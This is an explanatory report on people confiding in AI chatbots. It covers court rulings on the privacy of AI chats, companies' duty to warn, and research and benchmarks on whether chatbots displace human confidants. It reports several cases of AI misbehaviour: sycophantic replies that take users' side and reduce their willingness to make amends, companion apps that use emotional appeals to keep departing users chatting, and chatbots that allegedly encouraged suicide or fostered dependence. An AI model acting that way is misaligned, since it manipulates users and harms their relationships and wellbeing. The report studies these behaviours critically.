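Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant in New York, discussed his legal position with Claude. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that these conversations were not lawyer-client communications, because an AI has no law licence, according to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026). He also refused to protect them as work product, meaning material people prepare for a lawsuit. This was partly because public AI platforms have no duty of confidentiality, according to The Next Web's *A US judge ruled that a fraud defendant’s AI chats with Claude* (2026).

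Other judges disagree. A federal court in Michigan suggested that the work-product doctrine could cover a ChatGPT history, according to CDF Labor Law's *Are AI Chats Privileged?* (2026). Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge read the disputed chats in private, then rejected the argument that sharing information with ChatGPT necessarily gives up the protection.

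This disagreement hardly affects people who confide in AI, because a woman telling ChatGPT about her depression isn't preparing for a lawsuit. If she later fights for custody of her children or sues her employer for discrimination, the other side may be able to obtain those chats, as *Person is Having Convo with an AI* explains. Her therapist's notes would have more protection, although patients can lose that protection by making their mental health part of a case. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health plans and providers that bill them but not most consumer apps, according to Moen (2026) in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, a page published by an app maker.

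In a much more public case, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

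### Should there be an AI privilege?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people confide in AI much as they do in doctors, lawyers or therapists, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. The privacy scholar Peter Swire has suggested a narrower version in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, which would apply only where a chatbot clearly says it is acting as a doctor or lawyer.

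Robbins opposes any such privilege. He argues that courts protect relationships, and that a chatbot performing a therapist's exercises has no more of a relationship with its user than a calculator has with an accountant's client. He also thinks a privilege would mainly shield AI companies. The Tumbler Ridge case supports this concern, because a central issue is how ChatGPT replied to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving the privilege to the user instead of the company, as they do with therapy patients. But the people suing over Tumbler Ridge are mostly the user's victims, and a privilege she held could still have kept the replies from them.

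Robbins's claim that people don't need a privilege to be candid is less secure. He points out that they already tell unprotected services sensitive things, but many may not realise how exposed they are, since users rarely read the terms of use closely. In August 2026 OpenAI argued in a privacy lawsuit that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

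Robbins would rather have laws that limit what companies keep and how they use it, with judges deciding when to allow access. A New Jersey bill with a similar approach would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their storage to two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. A court can't order a company to hand over chats it has deleted, but many divorces take less than two years, so the chats could still be available during the case.

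### When the company tells somebody

OpenAI has its own version of the duty to warn. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) also allows it to disclose user data in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

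This process had flagged Van Rootselaar eight months before the shooting. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", an OpenAI vice president wrote to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and says it would now refer the first one.

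Looser criteria also mean more false alarms, possibly a great many. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of a million users are planning an attack. A process that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 1,009 referrals, fewer than 1% of them correct. A therapist has a few dozen patients and knows each of them. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that in the Tumbler Ridge case, the police knew about the killer's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. Lior favours a narrow legal duty for AI companies, partly because a broad one might encourage them to monitor everybody or to stop monitoring altogether.

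Under an earlier policy, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact must accept the role in advance. If the system detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that mentions self-harm but includes none of the chat.

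This lets another person know that something is wrong, which confiding in a machine would not otherwise do. It is least useful to people who have nobody to name. It could also make some users more guarded, as soldiers were on official health forms. Therapists have the same problem, but they can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session and answer questions about them.

Canada may soon regulate such decisions. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would set crisis intervention requirements for chatbot companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Companies would also have to disclose any criteria for passing chats to the police. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opponent of the bill predicts that companies would respond by reporting more sensitive conversations.

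### Dinner, lifts and noticing

Much of the help carers give comes after the conversation, and some of it, such as sitting with someone in hospital, still requires a person. An AI assistant with a memory, a browser and access to a payment card can now order dinner, remind someone to take their tablets and draw up a rota of visitors. Most people who confide in one probably haven't set it up to do these things.

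A therapist can notice a patient getting worse over several months, and AI can do part of this. OpenAI says ChatGPT has become better at recognising warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. But it relies mainly on what the user types. A therapist can see that a patient has lost weight and stopped shaving, and will probably ring him if he misses two sessions. If a user stops writing to a chatbot, the company can't tell whether he is in despair or feeling better.

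Noticing a problem doesn't help unless somebody also acts on it. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

For less urgent troubles, the main practical loss from confiding only in an AI is that nobody who could help finds out. A congregation that hears about a member's cancer can organise a rota of meals and lifts for months. An AI could run the rota better than most volunteers, but only if the congregation knows the member is ill. However, many people who hear about an illness offer help and never get in touch again.

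### What the listener gains

Confiding also affects the listener. In the diary study of couples, listening brought partners closer but slightly lowered women's mood. Similarly, Slepian and Greenaway (2018), in *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, found that people who had been told a secret felt closer to the person who confided in them, but that the secret could also weigh on their minds.

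Helping others generally seems to be good for the helper. In *Happy to help?*, Curry and colleagues (2018) pooled 27 experiments and found that acts of kindness raised the helper's well-being by 0.28 standard deviations. Those acts were mostly small favours, so the result may not extend to repeatedly supporting a friend through a divorce.

Because of these effects, whether an AI is a good substitute for a friend depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Suppose again that a talk with a friend is worth 1 to the speaker and a talk with an AI is worth *v*, and that the friend gains *w* from listening. Replacing the friend with the AI reduces their combined benefit by 1 + *w* − *v*. If *w* is 0.2, the AI talk has to be worth 1.2 to the speaker for the combined benefit to stay the same. If the friend is exhausted and listening would harm her, *w* is negative, and the two could be better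 off overall even if the speaker gets less from the AI than from the friend.

People may misjudge *w*. Some people in the Uswitch poll confided in AI partly to avoid burdening others. But Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley found in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022) that people who need help underestimate how willing others are to help and how good helping makes them feel. Some of the friends that AI users hoped to spare would probably have liked to be asked. These friends may also take the silence as a sign that their own troubles would be unwelcome, though nobody seems to have tested this.

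### Care without a carer

The sociologist Sherry Turkle made the best-known case against machine confidants in *Alone Together* (2011), when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. She describes Miriam, a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact. Miriam stroked Paro, a robot seal, told it that it was sad too, and seemed to take comfort from comforting it. The scene troubled Turkle because Paro understood nothing about what Miriam had lost.

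Sherry Turkle argues in *Alone Together* that people respond to signs of care whether or not anybody is behind them. A machine that produces these signs offers "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship", and in her view people who get used to it begin to find friends too demanding. Eventually they expect less of one another, and nobody asks why Miriam, an elderly woman in Turkle's study, had a robot keeping her company.

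"Illusion" is the weakest part of Turkle's argument, because most people who confide in ChatGPT know that it is software. They are no more deceived than a reader who cries over a novel. Her prediction about expectations doesn't depend on deception, though, and the trial evidence on it is mixed. People were less satisfied with their social lives after using a flattering AI than after using a neutral one, but a warmer AI did no detectable harm.

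Her opponents reply that relief is real whatever its source. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, point out that human empathy is tiring and favours people like ourselves, while an AI can respond patiently to anybody at any hour. But people want more than relief. Few would choose to spend their lives in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would make people feel they had friends while they were alone in a tank. Relief can also remove a reason to act. The man who shouted at his brother might have apologised if he had kept feeling bad. This second objection is weaker in bereavement, where there may be nothing to put right.

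Another reply is that human care is often absent, unkind or abusive. A teenager who tells his parents he is gay may lose his home, and a woman who tells her pastor that her husband hits her may be urged to forgive him. A chatbot can't throw the teenager out, and it can tell the woman about a refuge, but it might also comfort her just enough to make staying bearable. People whose carers treat them badly have good reason to turn elsewhere, but the woman still needs people who will take her in.

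On this view, critics should compare AI with the care people can actually get, not with an ideal friend. That is the right comparison for one person on one night, since a woman whose friends are all asleep loses little by opening ChatGPT. But the care people can get depends partly on what everybody else does. If she and her friends all turn to AI for years, they will have less practice at listening and less reason to think a call would be welcome, so fewer of them may be available when she needs a friend.

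The existing trials couldn't detect such a change because they gave AI to scattered individuals whose friends carried on as before. To detect it, researchers would have to give AI to whole groups, such as student halls, and compare them with halls that didn't get it.

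## Which features of an AI draw people away from others or send them back?

An AI that takes its user's side in a quarrel makes the user less willing to apologise, at least straight afterwards. Experiments also show that a companion app can keep a user chatting for another minute or so when they try to say goodbye. The evidence on constant availability, memory and persona is weaker because much of it is self-reported. Chatbots often suggest talking to someone, but it is much less clear how often people take the advice.

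### Drifting from tasks into confiding

Many people who confide in a general-purpose assistant opened it for something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal. Someone who asks an AI to tone down an angry email may explain why she is angry, and the reply may comfort her as well as fix the email. The next time she is upset, she already knows that the AI is good at comforting her.

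Shi and colleagues argue that an early choice between confiding in AI and in people makes the same choice more likely later, which they call path dependence. Their main evidence is a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which stated preferences shifted towards AI. Among participants assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the first fell by 5.4% and the second rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

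Nobody told the group with a free choice to confide, so it is closest to ordinary use. Its members moved towards AI almost as much as the people who had to talk about themselves.

Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. This shows that people can drift into AI companionship, but not how many people who vent over an email go any further. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a teenager first used ChatGPT for homework, then began confiding in it and eventually asked it for help with suicide. The teenager, Adam Raine, died at 16, and his family is suing OpenAI. According to the family's Senate testimony, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

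### A listener who is always free

People drift away from others and toward AI more easily when no one else is awake. Shi and colleagues, like Turkle, argue that a listener that is always available can make friends seem more demanding.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, heard something similar from 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Closeness that took little effort and was always available deepened these relationships. Participants said they had become less interested in romance with people, and that the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit. But they also said they had learned to communicate better and gained the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Higher standards can reduce contact with people without doing harm, as when a woman turns down a man who belittles her.

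The study had only 16 participants, several recruited from online communities about AI companions, so it can't show how common these changes are. It also can't separate the effect of availability from that of romance. Researchers could test availability by giving some people an assistant that is unavailable at night, but this would leave some users with nobody to talk to during those hours.

### Taking the user's side

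Sycophancy is the feature with the best experimental evidence. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of them on average.

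The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

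| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points (10%) |

The scales ran from 1 to 7, and each change is the effect of sycophantic replies relative to non-sycophantic ones. The effect was smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but it was still substantial for one short conversation.

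The flattery was not significantly less persuasive when its tone was less friendly or when people were told that an AI had written it. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are therefore unlikely to solve this problem. The flattery swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective, which is a concern because many people ask an AI to get an outsider's view.

In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest one reason for the effect. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If a chatbot discusses only the man's hurt feelings and never his brother's, he has less reason to wonder whether he should apologize.

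A friend might take his side too. The human advice in the comparison came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, whose writers had no friendship to protect. The experiments also had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so they can't show whether a more candid AI makes people more willing to apologise than they would be without AI.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they don't know who went on to apologise. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, AI sycophancy made little difference to how much time people spent with others. But total time doesn't show whether a particular relationship has broken down, since someone could see as many people as before and still not be speaking to his brother.

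Companies may also find flattery hard to give up. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the models more sycophantic without meaning to.

### Memory and persona

A chatbot that remembers users can feel like someone who knows them, and they can feel abandoned when it forgets. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who complained that a companion no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems". Another felt sad about "venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. Her sadness could lead her to look for company, or she could just tell the chatbot about it.

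Earlier confidences also change how models reply within a single conversation. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users make equally personal remarks after different conversation histories, some more intimate than others. The history especially affected whether the models accepted or challenged the user's view of events. Most of these differences were smaller but still detectable several turns after the conversation had returned to lighter topics. For several kinds of behaviour, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when people were drawing back from disclosure rather than opening up.

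This experiment used no real users, so it can't show that an AI's memory keeps people from their friends. But Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much an AI remembers between emotional conversations. Such a limit might slow attachment, but it would also stop the AI from asking a user whether he called his brother as he'd planned.

People who see a chatbot as more humanlike report larger effects on their social lives, and the role the chatbot plays may matter too. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found about 8,200 accounts of interactions with AI companions in 248,830 Reddit posts. They associated AI soulmates and romantic partners with strong attachment, but disruption to daily life, including damage to offline relationships, appeared more often in accounts of AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

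One explanation is that a coach gives advice about real people, and some of that advice goes wrong. Another is that people whose lives are already going badly are more likely to want a coach. The team inferred the harm from what people wrote, so we can't tell from the posts which explanation is right. But the posts suggest that developers should look for harm in other bots as well as romantic ones.

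### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal to stay, such as a plea or a tease. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played a user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell, so the "real farewells" described in the abstract did not come from real users. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies contained such an appeal, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

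To test whether a chatbot's appeals can keep people from leaving, researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Even when it pretended to grab them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

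People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and the team found no sign that enjoyment played a part. Many were also being polite. Among 250 people who wrote back after an appeal to stay, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

An extra 80 seconds with a chatbot won't end anyone's friendship. These participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the appeals could matter more to someone who has used an app for months and feels guilty about going out. The appeals can also backfire on the company, since another experiment found that they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

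General-purpose models also invite people to continue, though perhaps more gently. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in six-turn conversations with simulated users. The models invited the user to carry on or come back in all but 1.7% of the relevant conversations. The test may be too strict if it counts a routine offer of further help as an invitation.

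### Sending people back

A chatbot could use the same moment to encourage a user to contact someone. When the man says goodnight, it might suggest that he text his brother in the morning and offer to help with the wording. Encouragement at farewells wouldn't be enough on its own, because only about 12% of conversations in two of the datasets De Freitas and colleagues examined included a farewell.

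A chatbot that suggests a specific person to talk to seems more useful than one that praises friendship in general. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark of how models respond to people who seek companionship, includes a response in which Claude encouraged a user to "nurture the human connections in your life". The user still has to work out whom to call and what to say. If she has mentioned her sister's divorce, the chatbot could suggest asking her sister about it.

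Rehearsing with an AI may help people who know whom to talk to but dread the conversation. Some of the companion users interviewed by the Aalto team had done this, and Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their communication had improved. But rehearsing could also make people feel they have already talked enough, as flattery did in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

An AI can draft a message for the user to send, and a short summary could help someone who freezes in front of a therapist. Both depend on the AI being candid with the user. If it has spent an hour agreeing that the user's brother is to blame, the message will probably read like an accusation, and the summary will give the therapist a one-sided account.

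Models already make some of these suggestions. In 93.3% of the relevant tests in ImpactBench's simulated conversations, they coached users on protecting themselves and telling people they trusted. Shi and colleagues propose regular prompts to share a worry with a friend, relative or professional, but don't test them. None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive such prompts and then counted their conversations with others.

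The closest evidence is that referrals rose at English clinics that used the Limbic chatbot, which sent the referral itself. This is a reason to expect that people are more likely to contact someone if an AI gives them a message ready to send than if it only recommends reaching out, although asking a clinic for help is very different from calling an estranged brother.

### When a referral feels like rejection

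Repeated advice to see a professional could do harm. If a man tells a chatbot, and no one before it, that he was abused as a child, and it replies with a helpline number, he may conclude that the subject is too much for any listener. If he stops there, he loses the one conversation he was willing to have without finding a person to talk to instead. Repeating the advice also does little for a woman who can't afford therapy.

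Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Chen and Hiniker's participants described conflict when safety restrictions interrupted their relationships with an AI. Chen and Hiniker also cite work in which people who saw an AI as a companion experienced its sudden withdrawal as betrayal. But these people were attached to a particular companion, and someone confiding in ChatGPT for the first time may react differently.

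The objection applies mainly to referrals that replace a response. Kaffee and colleagues argue that people need both emotional support and appropriate limits, and found that models tended to favour one or the other. When a user with anxiety and depression called the conversations a lifesaver, Microsoft's Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional, while Claude offered comfort. A good friend would probably listen first, then offer comfort and suggest professional help.

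Someone in immediate danger needs to hear about emergency help, even if the referral feels cold. For less urgent troubles, a chatbot could suggest talking to someone once, explain why, and drop the subject if the user says no. It could also suggest a friend first, since being told to see a therapist may sound like a diagnosis.

### What the benchmarks reward

Several benchmarks now score models on these behaviours. *HumaneBench*, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' well-being and how easily instructions can override that protection (Rumage, 2025). One of its principles is that technology should foster healthy relationships, according to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*.

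| Benchmark | What models respond to | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | 368 AI-written messages based on Reddit posts | 4, from 2025 | All encouraged companionship more than they set limits |
| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios | 15, from 2025 | 67% turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests |
| EUDAIMONIA | 969 opening messages, a third of them real and the rest rewritten | 26, up to September 2026 | Failed 63% of checks on replacing human relationships |
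| ImpactBench | Six-turn chats with simulated users | 10, from 2026 | Avoided encouraging isolation in 23.3% of conversations |

According to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well under pressure in *HumaneBench*. On an adapted version in ImpactBench, newer models showed the desired behaviour in 64.4% of conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 34.0%. The two tests differ too much to show whether models have improved.

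*EUDAIMONIA* gives better evidence of change. Grok-3 broke 67.3% of the paper's rules, the worst result of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke 13.8%, the best result. GPT-6-Astra came second, while the Claude Opus models improved only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026. Letting models reason for longer made no difference. A company can evidently reduce these behaviours a great deal, but they don't decline automatically as models become more capable.

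Huang and colleagues built the benchmark from messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule, so the 63% in the table doesn't measure how often models try to replace people's friends in everyday use. They also count it as a failure if a model presents itself as able to comfort someone in distress. Training a model to pass could therefore produce the cold referrals that may stop people from confiding.

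*INTIMA* grades a single reply to each message, so it can't measure the effect of earlier confidences that Kwok and colleagues found. Kaffee and colleagues warn that models set fewer limits as users become more vulnerable, but this varied by model. With vulnerable users, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, set limits more often than Claude did.

ImpactBench uses longer conversations, but only 60 for each criterion, all with simulated users. An AI judge grades them. On four criteria that several experts also rated, the judge agreed with the expert majority 83.3% of the time. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the behaviour in only 20 of 33 assessments.

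The main weakness of all four benchmarks is that they grade what a model writes, not what happens in users' lives. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, an AI that tried to build relationships with people, which these benchmarks discourage, did no detectable harm to their social health over a month. A model could also get full marks for suggesting that a user call a friend, even if the user never does.

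## What should developers measure?

Developers should measure whether people who confide in an AI keep confiding in other people. The large laboratories mostly measure how their models reply to users who seem emotionally dependent, and estimate how many such users there are. These measurements don't show whether anyone has stopped calling a friend or seeing a therapist. To find out, a company has to ask users about their lives outside the chat and compare randomly assigned groups of them.

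### What the laboratories measure now

OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. The test covers signs that someone is exclusively attached to ChatGPT, to the detriment of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A model replies to a set of difficult conversations, and a second model judges whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies 50.7% of the time in August 2025 and 97.6% after an update that October.

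OpenAI built the test from conversations that its models were handling badly, so the first score doesn't mean ChatGPT fostered dependence in half of all emotional conversations. The scores are also a poor guide to long-term progress because the test keeps changing. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave the same August model 68.8%.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing models in longer conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% for emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. The failure rate therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.9% of replies, but OpenAI considers the two models comparable and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new one with real users. On a separate test for users under 18, the new model scored 92.1% and the old one 93.7%.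 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better under-18 result for the next model. In spoken conversation, GPT-Live-1 scored 82%, compared with 88% for the older voice mode.

Like the outside benchmarks, these tests grade what a model writes. OpenAI also studies users, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million people would show these signs each week.

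OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change estimates of anything this rare. Suppose 0.05% of users are attached, and the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. The estimated rate would be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flagged users would not be attached.

In an earlier study of ChatGPT, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so averages aren't enough. The study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), the 10% of users who spent the most time with ChatGPT were almost three times as likely as the bottom 10% to feel distress if it was unavailable.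 This distress doesn't measure substitution, because people can miss a confidant badly whether or not it replaced a human one.

Anthropic uses the term disempowerment for cases where Claude distorts people's beliefs, values or actions. To look for signs of it, the company had Claude rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe attachment to Claude in roughly 1 in 1,200 conversations, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependency, such as being unable to get through the day without Claude. Anthropic says it can't confirm harm from snapshots of people's conversations. These rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

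Among studies by AI labs, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closest to measuring substitution. It surveyed about 2,000 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. Anthropic also interviewed 578 users about their relationships, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Of those interviewed, 7% had started asking AI for help instead of other people, and 4% had used AI to replace some of their emotional exchanges with other people. Another 8% used AI to prepare for conversations, 10% used it to work through feelings or understand other people, and 48% said it had changed nothing.

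Users' ratings of their relationships did not change significantly over the six months. But the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and the 7% may include people who now ask Claude instead of a colleague about a spreadsheet. Even so, the interviews provided information that reliance scores don't, and other companies could easily ask their users similar questions.

### What the law requires

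Laws on companion chatbots have focused on suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the procedure. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued.

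An early version of the bill, which AI Frontiers described in May 2025, would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals and design that encourages more use. Legislators dropped the ban on unpredictable rewards before the bill passed.

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The law doesn't require operators to publish any figures.

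In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules on human-like AI that would require providers not to make replacing social contact a design goal, and to assess how dependent users had become. The first rule concerns what a company intends, so a company could comply and still replace a great deal of social contact. To detect this, regulators would need a measure of how users' social contact changes.

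California's count of crisis referrals can't measure whether confiding in AI replaces or complements human support. The number might rise because the service has more users, because more of them are suicidal or because the company has made its software more sensitive. It includes people who saw a helpline number and closed the app. It leaves out nearly all ordinary confiding, since most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel or a bereavement aren't suicidal.

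### Heavy use and lost contact

Reliance rates have a different problem, which is that they don't show whether users confide less in other people. A widow who tells ChatGPT that she couldn't face the evenings without it may count as attached, even if she sees her daughter as often as she always did. A man who calmly asks it about his marriage twice a month would not be flagged, though he might have stopped talking to his sister about the marriage.

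Time spent is even less informative. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* warns against describing heavy AI use as attachment or addiction. Addiction usually means losing control over something and continuing despite the harm it does. Someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot could fit that description, or could be using it to write a novel.

Anthropic's survey gives some support to this warning. Time spent on Claude's chat service, days of use and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four kinds of well-being the company measured. However, people who felt that their use was deliberate and under their control tended to rate their relationships more highly (a correlation of 0.29), Huxiu reports. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot without thinking when they could have asked a friend, in which case loneliness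 would cause the habit.

A company that reports heavy use should state the number of hours without diagnosing the users. If it wants to know whether they have lost control over their use or lost contact with other people, it needs to ask them about each directly.

### Five measures of human contact

The measures below would cover most of what matters in judging whether AI replaces human confidants. The two-week and one-month periods are somewhat arbitrary, but a company should fix them in advance and keep to them.

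| Measure | Definition | Source of data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced confidences | Share of troubles told to an AI that the user would otherwise have told a person | A short survey soon after the conversation, checked against an experiment | People guess wrongly about what they would have done |
| Onward disclosure | Share of troubles told to an AI that the user tells a person within two weeks | A follow-up survey | Many users would have told someone anyway |
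| Completed referrals | Share of suggestions to seek help that end with the user reaching someone | A follow-up survey, or confirmation from the service with the user's consent | The service may be full, or the user may no longer need it |
| Confidants and time together | Number of people the user confided in over the past month, and hours spent with friends and family | Repeated surveys and brief daily questions | Seeing people doesn't always mean confiding in them |
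| Professional visits | Appointments attended with therapists and doctors, and private conversations with clergy | Surveys, or health records with consent | People also stop going because they recover |

When developers ask users whom they would have told instead of the AI, they should offer separate answers for friends, family, therapists, clergy and nobody, as well as "the same person, but later". Without that last option, people who only postponed a conversation would have to answer as if they had given it up or as if nothing had changed.

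Onward disclosure is the easiest of the five measures to misread, because a rate of, say, 30% means little until a company compares it with another group's rate.

Telling other people what they told an AI isn't always good for users. Anthropic found cases in its study of disempowerment where people sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some said the message "wasn't me". A follow-up survey should therefore ask whether users are glad they told the other person, and it shouldn't count a message that an AI wrote and sent as the user talking to someone.

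Companies can most easily count the referrals they offer, but the number of completed referrals will be much lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot suggests a counselling service to 1,000 people. Of these, 200 open the link, 60 contact the service and 25 see a counsellor within two months. The company could report 1,000 referrals offered or 25 completed. Counting the steps in between is also useful because it shows where people give up. If 60 people ask for help and only 25 get it, rewording the chatbot's suggestion won't make much difference.

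The last two measures are about whether people have enough help, as well as whether they have any. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that about two-thirds of students in England who used chatbots this way wanted more support than they were getting, although nearly all of them also had help from friends, family or services. A company that asked only whether its young users had someone else to turn to would have missed that need.

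Developers should break down every result by users' isolation, age and access to professional care. If a feature leads people without a therapist to find one and people with a therapist to cancel, the average change in therapy use could be zero even though both groups changed a great deal. Developers need to record users' characteristics before the study starts. If they measure isolation afterwards, the isolated group will include people whom the AI isolated, biasing the comparison.

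### Why chat logs are not enough

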